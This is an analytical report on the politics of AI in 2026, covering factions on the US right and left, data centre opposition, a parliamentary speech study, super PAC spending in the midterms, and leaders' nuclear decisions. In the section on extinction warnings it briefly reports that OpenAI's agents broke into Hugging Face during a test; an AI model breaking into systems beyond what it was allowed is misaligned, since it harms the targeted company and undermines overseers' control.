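The technology investors and their allies in government include Sacks, Marc Andreessen, Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Cruz. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) summarises their beliefs that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects established firms and helps China, and that one federal law should override the states. They also have a partisan reason to prefer federal rules, because without preemption, Democrats in California and New York could in practice set the rules that companies follow in Texas.

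Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, told the broadcaster Glenn Beck that the country should promote open-source AI, which anyone can download and run, so that a future Democratic administration could not restrict people to government-approved models. He also argued that AI would enlarge the economy rather than take a share from workers, according to PolitiBrawl's *Top conservative podcasters spar over the coming AI future*.

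Beck was not reassured. Many conservatives believe that technology companies and the government worked together to suppress their opinions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lonsdale concludes from this that the government must not control AI, while Beck and many populists fear that the companies would suppress them again with a more powerful tool.

The populists also have other reasons, which vary from person to person. Hawley, Bannon and Greene have attacked the companies' power, and Greene also objected that the moratorium violated states' rights. Paxton still wants light regulation that doesn't hold back innovation, but she told Woolf that "we don't beta-test on our kids". DeSantis was about to seek his own limits on chatbots for children when the second attempt at preemption began. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies for safeguards, compared the moratorium to free trade agreements,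 another policy that put innovation first and had consequences for Americans. The comparison suits an audience that blames those agreements for factory closures.

Religion matters to some of them as well. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, considers it blasphemous to try to build something greater than the human mind. Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks the central issue for the right is "man's place in the cosmos". A group of Christian ministers took a milder position when they wrote to the White House in May 2025, asking for AI to accelerate responsibly.

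The division widened in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that in May more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed a letter asking him to have powerful models tested and approved before release, and that technology billionaires persuaded him to back away from an order on the subject. In September Trump called the dangers of AI a "hoax". More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Trump's dismissal did not silence Republican politicians, even though he sways many Republican voters. But a dozen is a small share of the party in Congress, and telling a reporter that a risk is serious is politically safer than voting against the president.

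Each camp also claims to speak for Trump's voters. Humans First, whose chair Amy Kremer was a Tea Party leader, protests against data centres and says it represents the president's base. Conservative outlets have disowned the group, critics say it is a front for the left, and a source told Axios that it has no influence in the White House (*AI scrambles the political map*).

### Why the left is divided

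Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, objects mainly to how AI's benefits and harms will be distributed. In October 2025 he published a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop companies building new AI data centres nationwide. Gage describes people with similar views as "AI populists", for whom the problem is who controls the technology rather than the technology itself.

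Democrats closer to the industry want AI to spread and government to manage the consequences. Colorado Governor Jared Polis, for example, asked for a rewrite of the state's AI discrimination law and eventually got it. In May 2026 he signed a replacement based on notifying people, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

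Others argue from election results. Adam Kovacevich, a Democrat who worked at Google and founded the trade group Chamber of Progress, observed that Democratic candidates for governor did better in 2026 if they had not supported data centre bans. The Blaze's *Don’t be fooled by Bernie Sanders — tech won the midterms* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, uses this to argue that Democrats did not win by opposing technology. The comparison is weak because candidates who supported bans may have run in harder states.

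In New York, the two wings agreed on a goal but not on the details. In 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul, a centrist, imposed a one-year moratorium on data centres, the first to cover a whole state. Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator who had wanted three years, toured the state to press Hochul to sign a stronger law. *The Two Trillion Dollar Question* (2026), a post on the conservative blog Hot Air, quotes Rogé Karma of *The Atlantic*, who wrote after the midterms that Democrats have no plan to regulate AI and "don't even agree on what problems need to be solved". The post is partisan, but Karma's examples support his claim. Some candidates wanted data centres to pay for their own electricity, others wanted to end their tax breaks or give towns a veto, and a few wanted to stop construction.

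### How politicians use extinction warnings

During the moratorium fight, the Alliance for Secure AI bought advertisements aimed at conservatives that quoted past warnings by Cruz and other conservatives about superhuman AI "going rogue". Republicans could not easily dismiss a warning from Cruz as left-wing. Most groups in the coalition, however, were campaigning on other issues.

Extinction became a common subject in Congress only after two events in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everybody. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger thezvi relays an account by Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. Soares had arranged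 to meet one representative in Washington, but about six members of Congress came in to ask basic questions, such as how much time was left. According to the blog, the book had already persuaded Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

Some Democrats now use these warnings in ordinary political arguments. Sanders cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20%. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Among Republicans, Hawley has called AI a threat, and Fiefia wants the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a cross-party group in the House, began in November 2026 with two Democratic chairs, one Republican chair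 and more than two dozen members.

People dismiss the warnings for opposite reasons. The industry's allies in the Trump administration see "doomerism" as an obstacle to growth. Roger McNamee, an investor and fierce critic of the technology companies, thinks talk of "p-doom" (the probability that AI causes a catastrophe) helps them raise money by making their products look revolutionary. He told Woolf that a system that applies statistics to stored data cannot create an existential risk, except by causing so much unemployment that a violent revolution follows.

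Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which happens when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Expensive safety rules would hurt a start-up more than a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so a large developer could profit from frightening the public. In reply, thezvi points out that AI companies discourage staff from talking about extinction, and that worried employees often resign before they speak. A company that wanted to spread fear would presumably encourage them to speak.

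The reply and the industry's campaign against SB 1047 both count against the idea that the whole industry is behind the warnings. The reply is weaker against a claim about one company, since Anthropic did break with its rivals over the moratorium. The design of the rules is a better test of motive. The FRONTIER Act's threshold exempts small developers, so the act would be a poor way to keep them out of the market. In any case, evidence about motives cannot settle how dangerous AI is, because a company can benefit from a warning that is true.

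Campaigners have increasingly linked the risk of extinction to more familiar worries. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI divides the movement's concerns into immediate harms and long-term risks, and voters can picture the victims of the immediate harms. In September 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine appeared before Congress after the death of their 16-year-old son, and Matthew told senators that a chatbot had encouraged the boy to take his own life. Casar promised to protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). According to ynet, safety campaigners succeeded in the midterms by turning the abstract fear of extinction into concerns about jobs, child safety and data centres.

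The combination brings in many more supporters, but they may not want the same laws. A parent who wants age limits on chatbots and a union that wants protection from layoffs have no particular reason to care about testing frontier models. Concern about extinction was also widespread, but AI was not among voters' top priorities. David Shor, a Democratic pollster, found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival", although the word "could" makes that statement easy to accept. Shor ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, even after a week in which its importance had risen as much as in the whole previous year.

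### Why opposition to data centres crosses party lines

A data centre gives people something nearby to oppose. In a May 2026 Gallup survey, 7 in 10 Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and opponents of development won 40. Gage reports that almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio and that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These places are not typical, since a measure usually reaches the ballot because residents have already organised. Even so, the results suggest that opposition was not limited to one party's voters.

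People in either party can oppose a data centre without giving up any of their beliefs. A conservative can object to a distant corporation overriding a small town, often with a tax break and a secret agreement, and a progressive can object to a rich company using public resources and raising everybody's electricity bills. Gay Nicholson, an environmental campaigner in upstate New York, asked Governor Kathy Hochul not to leave small rural towns at the mercy of "an extractive industry", and a Republican in Texas might say the same. The two need not agree on whether AI will take jobs or escape human control.

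The buildings also give people a way to act on a more general unease, because a town council can refuse a building permit, while few people can influence how OpenAI trains a model. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters were not really angry about any one thing AI had done but felt "the world was spinning faster" and out of their control (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

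Members of Congress, unlike voters, are clearly divided by party on data centres. Newsweek used votes and public statements to score every member from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) on five subjects. On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. This suggests that party predicts little about a lawmaker's position on AI safety, though similar averages can hide deep disagreement within a party, as the Republican dispute over preemption shows.

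Issue polarisation on AI may begin with data centres. According to ynet, no Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned them between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 cycle. After Hochul's order, a White House official accused Democrats of wanting to "stifle innovation" and weaken the country against China. Republican voters who dislike a local project now hear their party's leaders defend the industry and Democrats attack it. On climate change, similar messages from the parties came before a wide gap opened between their voters.

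### AI and work in 33 parliaments

In most democracies with several parties, populists have parties of their own, so we can see whether they treat AI differently from other parties. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) uses 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A search in many languages found 19,411 that might concern AI. From these, a language model identified 5,317 about AI and work, and recorded whether each one presented AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response it proposed. The model was not given the speaker's party. Its classification of whether a speech concerned AI and work matched a researcher's hand coding for 97.8% of 538 speeches.

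AI is still a minor subject in parliaments. Speeches that might concern it rose from 1.06% of the total in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of these that dealt with work rose from 18% to 34%. Party families differed in what they said about AI and work, but none talked about it much more than the others.

| Party family | AI's effect on work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about 9 in 10 speeches, opportunity in fewer than 1 in 3 | Regulation and restriction |
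| Green | More often a threat | Split evenly between regulation and support for adoption |
| Social democratic | Threat and opportunity about equally | Support for adoption |
| Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical right | Opportunity in 80–86% of speeches, threat in about a third | Support for adoption |

The proportions count only speeches that took a clear view, and a speech could mention both threat and opportunity. Across all parties, investment and support for adoption made up 55% of the proposed responses, regulation 22%, training 21% and compensation for workers 2%.

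Radical-right parties' speeches on AI resemble those of the mainstream right. This is surprising because earlier research found that workers whose jobs are at risk from automation are more likely to support radical-right parties, which gives these parties a reason to campaign against AI. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that AI fits easily into what the parties already say about national strength and the danger of falling behind, whereas stronger rights at work do not.

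The study sorts parties by ideology, not by populism, although many radical-right parties and some radical-left ones are populist under Mudde's definition. These two families take opposite positions on AI, so populism alone seems a poor guide to a party's view of it. This fits Mudde's description of populism as a "thin-centred" ideology.

The study does not cover Hawley or Sanders, because it uses lower-house debates and both are senators. It also examines work rather than existential risk, and speeches rather than laws. The largest group of proposals for regulation concerned copyright, the creative industries and the media, so even a speech in favour of restricting AI may have little to do with controlling powerful models.

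### Are populists and technology companies natural allies?

Populist leaders and technology founders are arguably natural allies. Both complain about regulators, established media and professional gatekeepers. Online platforms also let a leader speak directly to a mass following, which Weyland considers central to populism. Companies can offer money, and a leader who dominates the government can quickly help them in return. In the United States, investors such as Andreessen gave heavily to Republicans in 2026 while the administration fought state AI laws on the industry's behalf.

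One can argue just as easily that populists and the AI industry are natural enemies. A few very rich, unelected people are building a technology that most voters worry about, so they fit the populist image of a corrupt elite very well. Bannon's "tech bros" and Casar's "AI billionaires" are largely the same people.

Populists and technology companies are neither natural allies nor natural enemies. Bannon, Hawley and Greene did not support the moratorium, even though large companies badly wanted it and senior officials were promoting it. But radical-right parties are not attacking AI in parliament, and Trump calls its dangers a hoax.

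Three things seem to explain a populist's position better than populism itself. The first is the rest of their ideology, which separates the radical left from the radical right in the 33 parliaments. The second is whom they consider the elite. Lonsdale fears officials who would approve AI models, and Bannon fears the owners of the companies. The third is whether they are in power. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity, even after accounting for ideology, country and year. They do not claim that taking office causes the difference, though governments have to answer for economic growth. The split on the American right fits the pattern, since Sacks and Lutnick defended the industry while holding office in the administration, and Bannon attacked it from a podcast.

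None of these conditions is permanent. By April 2026, the date of the last speeches studied, AI had not yet caused large, visible job losses in most of these countries. Chueri and Törnberg think such losses could strengthen demands for compensation or give radical-right parties a reason to turn against the technology they now promote.

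## How much did AI matter in the 2026 US midterm elections?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and many of the winners had campaigned against data centres or technology billionaires. AI as an issue probably helped some of them a little, but most of the evidence suggests that a national swing against Trump would have elected most of them anyway. Two networks of donors from the AI industry also spent more than $100 million on the elections. One network's candidates won far more often than the other's, but win rates are a poor measure of what the money achieved.

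### Two networks of donors

Technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, in August 2025. Its main donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm a16z has invested billions of dollars in AI companies, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. They want light regulation of AI under a single national framework instead of separate state laws.

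The network copied a method that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), its advertisements would discuss subjects voters already cared about, such as jobs and immigration, and might not mention AI. People who voted for a candidate after seeing one of these advertisements were therefore not endorsing the industry's policy, which they may never have heard of.

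Public First campaigns for stricter oversight. Brad Carson, a former Democratic representative, leads it with Chris Stewart, a Republican. Anthropic pledged $20 million in February 2026, and Scripps News later found that the company had supplied half of the $80 million raised by the network's main group, Public First Action. Both networks promote AI and get most of their money from technology donors, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, so their dispute is largely within the industry.

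Each network backed both Democrats and Republicans, since neither party could pass a federal AI law alone. Leading the Future spent more than $1 million to help Melissa Bean, an Illinois Democrat, beat several left-wing rivals, and $1.4 million on four Texas Republicans, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Public First spent more than $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. It also supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has proposed evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

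By late September the four major AI super PACs had spent $28 million supporting 21 Democrats and nearly $19 million supporting 30 Republicans, according to a *New York Times* analysis quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. The *Times* noted that the groups were courting people likely to hold power in the next Congress.

### Why the spending totals differ

News reports give very different sums for the same network because some count promises, some count donations and others count spending.

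| Network | Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | About $100 million | Backing announced at the launch in August 2025 | Mills |
| Leading the Future | More than $125 million | Money raised in 2025 | Fox News |
| Leading the Future | $140 million | Money that the network said donors had committed | NDTV Profit |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | Spending on the midterms | NDTV Profit |
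| Public First | $50 million | Fundraising goal in February 2026 | Los Angeles Times |
| Public First Action | $80 million | Money raised, as reported after the June primary in New York | Scripps News |
| Public First | More than $63 million | Spending on the midterms, by the group's own count | NDTV Profit |

Leading the Future had only about $70 million in the bank at the start of 2026, before most of the primaries, so the $125 million probably included pledges that donors had not yet paid. Some of the pledged money never arrived, including $25 million of the $50 million that the Brockmans pledged.

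On these figures, the network that wanted stricter rules outspent the one that wanted lighter rules, but the industry's critics did not necessarily have more money overall. According to Miller and colleagues, Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to political causes, mainly Republican ones. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million, more than the two AI networks combined.

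Totals for a single race can differ too. Reported support for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, ranges from just over $2 million to $4.8 million. The lowest figure covers only American Mission, the arm of Leading the Future that supports Republicans. The highest covers a newer, closely linked super PAC that worked through two campaign arms.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, was the main sponsor of the RAISE Act, a fairly strong AI transparency law that the state adopted in December 2025. He then ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, a wealthy part of Manhattan where the Democratic primary decides who wins the seat. He proposed mandatory reporting and independent safety tests for frontier models, and emergency plans that might include a way to shut AI systems down. In April he added a tax on AI companies to fund direct payments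 to people who lose work.

Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores. The network wanted to make an example of him, as Fairshake had done in 2024 when it spent over $40 million against the Ohio senator Sherrod Brown, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. The advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, taking donations from its employees and receiving support from rival super PACs. They did not argue against AI regulation, since Manhattan Democrats would have been hard to persuade.

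These attacks brought Bores more than $19 million from super PACs that favour AI safety, by Transformer's count, including over $13 million from a Public First affiliate that Anthropic funds indirectly. Bloomberg later put Public First's share at $15 million. Another $3.3 million came from a group funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from a group backed by AI workers and people connected to the AI safety movement.

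On 23 June Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, by 39% to about 35%. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 10.8%, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*.

Lasher had help beyond the $8 million spent on his side. The former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million on his behalf, which made the total outside money on his side nearly equal to the $19 million on the other. Lasher also had endorsements from Governor Kathy Hochul and from Jerry Nadler, the retiring representative, for whom he had once worked.

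Bores's position had improved during the campaign. Bettors on the prediction market Kalshi gave him a 10% chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, and a 31% chance the day before the vote. Lasher's chance also rose, from 61% to 68%, so Bores seems to have gained mostly at the expense of the other candidates. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind, and polls in May had the two within four points of each other. The attacks may have helped him by turning a local race into national news, but his own side's advertising or ordinary campaigning might also explain the gain.

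Lasher was not a clear ally of the industry either. He supported a national moratorium on new data centres and wage insurance for workers, and in his victory speech he promised not to take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" interested in the race. A Democratic voter who wanted tighter control of AI could have chosen either man, so the primary is a weak test of whether AI safety wins votes.

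### What the donors did next

After the primary, OpenAI employees objected strongly to Brockman's donations. In late September he told them he would not give Leading the Future the second $25 million because the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Representative Greg Casar claimed the decision as a success for progressives and urged all Democrats to refuse money from AI billionaires.

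In mid-October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, also said he would stop donating. He started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and the Democrats.

Meta also reduced its political spending, although nobody has shown that the Bores race was the reason. The company had put $65 million into its own super PACs and took back $25 million in July and August, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them.

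Leading the Future still had money, and in September it announced another $2 million for Republican Senate candidates. But it had lost credibility, which is harder to replace, because its threat to unseat politicians works only if they think the network will carry it out again. Bores was the only candidate the network had opposed by the time of his primary, and attacking him had embarrassed its best-known donor and brought in millions for the other side. Brown, the target of the earlier cryptocurrency campaign, won a Senate seat again in November.

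### Why the win rates mislead

In Bloomberg's early count, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won (85%), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided, so its final total could be from 41 to 43. Public First backed so few candidates that two more wins would have raised its rate to 71%.

A network can achieve a high win rate by backing likely winners. Suppose neither network changed any votes. One backs 40 candidates with a 95% chance of winning and 8 with a 40% chance, so it can expect about 41 winners. The other backs 7 candidates with a 95% chance and 10 with a 35% chance, so it can expect about 10. These chances are invented, but they reproduce both networks' results.

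Leading the Future backed many likely winners. Bloomberg noted that it supported plenty of candidates in safe seats, many with little record on AI. In the Senate primaries, it backed Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, who were already Trump-endorsed front-runners, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*.

Money can still matter in a safe seat if the primary is close. Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican, won a crowded primary after Leading the Future bought advertisements for her. To test whether the advertisements helped, a researcher would need to compare her with similar candidates who had no such support, or compare polls from before and after the advertisements ran.

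Most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost in November, as WIRED found and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* repeats. They included Buckhout and Montana's Aaron Flint. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of the industry, had spent more than $1 million against Flint. Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. These losses don't show that the network's support hurt its candidates, because Republicans were losing close races all over the country.

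A winning candidate may also disappoint donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, and he came out in favour of state AI regulations that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's biggest beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails". But blocking a bill takes far fewer allies than passing one, and a donor with access to a few well-placed lawmakers may be able to weaken a law without having changed any election result.

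### What voters told the pollsters

An NBC News exit poll seems to put AI near the centre of the election. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 56% of voters called data centres either "crucial" to their vote for Congress (23%) or a "major" factor in it (33%), and that 76% would oppose a new data centre in their own community. Two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good.

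CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. This may be the same finding reported twice, because the networks may have shared their interviews, as in 2025. That year, one polling firm ran the Voter Poll for the national news organisations, according to SSRS's *State level findings 2025 voter polls*.

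News outlets also differ in how they describe the NBC question. Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres, whereas The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says the 56% were rating "AI and data centers". Under either description, the 56% would include someone who voted over a noisy data centre and a higher electricity bill but had no opinion on how to regulate frontier AI.

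In other polls, AI ranked close to the bottom of voters' concerns. Mills reports that Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said in a webinar that AI came last, at 1%, when the firm asked voters after the election what had driven their vote. In Wisconsin, a Marquette poll before the election found strong opposition to data centres, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, from Boston 25 News, reports that most of the roughly 80,000 voters in the nationwide AP Voter Poll named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue.

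Both sets of results can be accurate because they answer different questions. A voter asked whether data centres were a major factor can say yes, and also say yes about food prices, health care and corruption. Asked which one mattered most, the same voter will probably name food prices. Rating questions make a common complaint look important, while single-answer questions miss anything that is most people's third or fourth concern. David Shor's ranking of issues suggests that AI ranked even lower for many voters.

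Neither kind of question measures whether AI changed the result. Someone who has voted Democratic in every election may sincerely call data centres crucial. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a local data centre but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates, so for many of them this opposition does not seem to have changed their vote. However, 1% is enough to matter in a very close race, since the margin changes by two points if one voter in a hundred switches from the Republican to the Democrat.

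### Did AI change people's votes?

The best evidence that AI mattered comes from an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. In the survey, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed having a data centre in their community. Of these opponents, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican.

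Much of that 23-point lead would exist even if nobody had voted over data centres, because Democrats are more likely to oppose them. If Democrats, Republicans and independents each made up a third of the sample, 39% of opponents would be Democrats and 27% would be Republicans. That gap would account for about half of the lead, and independents who disliked Trump could account for much of the rest.

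Opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. This makes the link harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show whether people's views on data centres or their voting intentions came first. Someone who had already decided to vote Democratic because of prices might have adopted the party's view after hearing its candidates attack data centres. The survey also recorded voting intentions in August, before the campaign's final months. Asking the same people about data centres early in the year and about their vote in November would have been a better test.

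Professional campaigners thought the issue was losing Republicans votes. Jon Husted, who lost his Ohio Senate seat to Brown, had voted for tax breaks for data centre developers, and the committee that helps elect Republican senators warned that data centres were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Ohio also had many local ballot measures on data centres, so if AI decided any Senate race, it was most likely this one.

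The Texas result is harder to interpret. Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make his state the centre of AI development, then announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause was in name only, and she defeated him. Voters may have punished him for his original position, disbelieved his new one, or removed him for reasons unrelated to data centres. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, also became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, and he won another term.

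Democrats had a 21-point lead over Republicans on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to a Hart Research exit poll reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power, the advocacy group that publicised the figure, had argued throughout the campaign that the issue would help Democrats. Voters can also prefer a party on an issue without basing their vote on it.

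### A complaint about prices and the rich

Some voters who objected to AI may really have been objecting to the cost of living or to the power of wealthy people. Several winning Democrats encouraged them to connect these issues. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, described politics as a contest of "top versus bottom", and Hinojosa called her own politics "economic populism", according to Common Dreams' *From Maine to Michigan to Texas, 'Rise of Real Economic Populism'*. Both ran against candidates whom Elon Musk had spent money to support. Their speeches were populist in Mudde's sense, and technology billionaires were only part of the elite they attacked.

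Cygnal's results support this interpretation. Voters put AI last among their reasons for voting, but when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they listed AI companies and data centres along with health insurers and pharmaceutical companies. They seem to have added AI to the industries they already resented.

Prices can't be the whole explanation. When the August survey asked opponents of data centres for their reasons, 28% cited the environment, 15% the quality of life nearby, 13% distrust of AI or its makers, and only 10% utility bills. CBS News also found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good were the ones who opposed local data centres, so opinions of AI itself seem to have played some part.

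A politician could turn even a warning about extinction into a complaint about the rich. In his victory speech, the Georgia senator Jon Ossoff said that "tech titans build bunkers" while they warn that their own product might kill everybody. Listeners could find this outrageous without believing the warning.

### The national swing

Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and 228 House seats, and nearly every demographic group moved towards them compared with 2024, according to The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins*. They took Senate seats in Kansas, Iowa, South Carolina, Texas and Ohio.

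Voters had strong reasons for this that did not involve AI. About 6 in 10 disapproved of Trump's performance, and about 4 in 10 told the AP Voter Poll that they had used their vote for Congress to oppose him. Trump had started a war with Iran that sharply raised petrol prices. The Bangladesh Chronicle's *US midterm results* reproduces interviews in which Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said "We won on affordability" and also mentioned the war and corruption. The AP's figures make it hard to accept the view of Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute, who told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

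The pattern by age also counts against AI as the main cause. Voters under 30 moved towards the Democrats by 32 points, more than any other group that The American Conservative mentions. Yet in the May Fox News poll they were less likely than older voters to put the public interest ahead of innovation in AI. Young people may instead worry that AI threatens the careers they are starting, as younger union members in Michigan told the Democratic adviser Andrew Mamo. But if concern about AI had driven the swing, the older voters who most wanted safeguards would probably have shifted more.

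Opinion on data centres changed quickly. In September 2025, 44% of Americans supported building them and 42% opposed it, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*. Opposition then grew during the same months in which Trump's party was losing support, but that timing does not show that one caused the other.

A national swing, rather than AI, explains most of the Democratic gains. Opposition to data centres may have added a point or two in places such as Ohio, where the issue was prominent and the Republican had a record to attack. Concern about frontier AI or extinction probably changed very few votes on its own. The published evidence so far consists mainly of polls and of stories about individual winners, and the stories leave out Democrats who attacked data centres and lost. A fair test would compare Democrats who campaigned on AI with Democrats who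 did not, in districts with similar voting histories and equally strong Republican opponents. If those who campaigned on AI made clearly larger gains, the issue probably won votes.

### What the parties took from the result

Politicians act on what they believe won the election, even if they are wrong. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters' anger about AI more than the industry's advertising. Senator Ed Markey promised to send technology companies a very large number of subpoenas. Carson of Public First thinks politicians in both parties will have to be critical of technology companies by 2028.

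Some Republicans drew a similar lesson. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the party's message about beating China "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". Trump kept pressing for construction, and within days of the vote he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas.

The Democrats' enthusiasm for regulation also has limits. The Lever reported in August that the five members of Jeffries's commission on AI had received unusually large support from super PACs, executives and investors connected to AI. Even a united party would need Republican help, because it takes 60 senators to end debate on a bill and the Democrats have 54, and Trump can veto anything that passes.

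## Do leaders' dispositions change decisions about powerful technology?

A leader's beliefs and earlier life probably influence whether a country tries to build nuclear weapons, but nobody has measured the effect reliably. Nuclear weapons offer more evidence than other technologies because many countries could have built them, few tried, and historians can often name the person who decided. A leader's influence is hard to separate from the effect of the dangers the country faced, because those dangers may also have brought the leader to power.

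### Fear, pride and the bomb

A government cannot predict whether a nuclear bomb will make its country safer. The bomb might deter an invasion, or provoke a rival and frighten off an ally. Hymans (2006), in *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, argues that leaders therefore decide based on their sense of what the nation naturally stands for and how high it naturally ranks. They form this sense by comparing the nation with a particular rival or group of rivals, so the same leader may be hostile towards one country and relaxed about another.

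Hymans sorts leaders into four types according to two beliefs about their nation and its rival. An "oppositional" leader sees the rival as an enemy that has nothing in common with the nation, while a "sportsmanlike" leader sees it as a competitor within some wider community. A "nationalist" believes the nation is naturally the rival's equal or superior, while a "subaltern" believes the nation naturally ranks below the rival.

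| Type of leader | Emotion towards the rival | Seek the bomb? | Develop nuclear technology independently? | Seek a nuclear ally's protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppositional nationalist | Fear and pride | Likely | Likely | Uncertain to likely |
| Oppositional subaltern | Fear | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Sportsmanlike nationalist | Pride | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Sportsmanlike subaltern | Neither | Unlikely | Unlikely | Uncertain to unlikely |

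Fear makes a leader overestimate the threat, think in simpler terms and want to act quickly. It also makes the leader want to feel less afraid, and a powerful weapon can bring that relief even if the danger stays the same. Pride makes the leader confident that the country can build the bomb and avoid accidents with it. A proud leader also prefers to act alone, even when an ally could protect the country more cheaply. Together, the two emotions lead to a hasty decision with little study of the alternatives.

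A frightened leader without pride would doubt the country's ability to manage a bomb and seek an ally's protection. A proud leader without fear might have no wish for a bomb yet still build reactors and reject the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars the rest from having them. Many other analysts, unlike Hymans, treat such behaviour as a sign of a hidden weapons programme.

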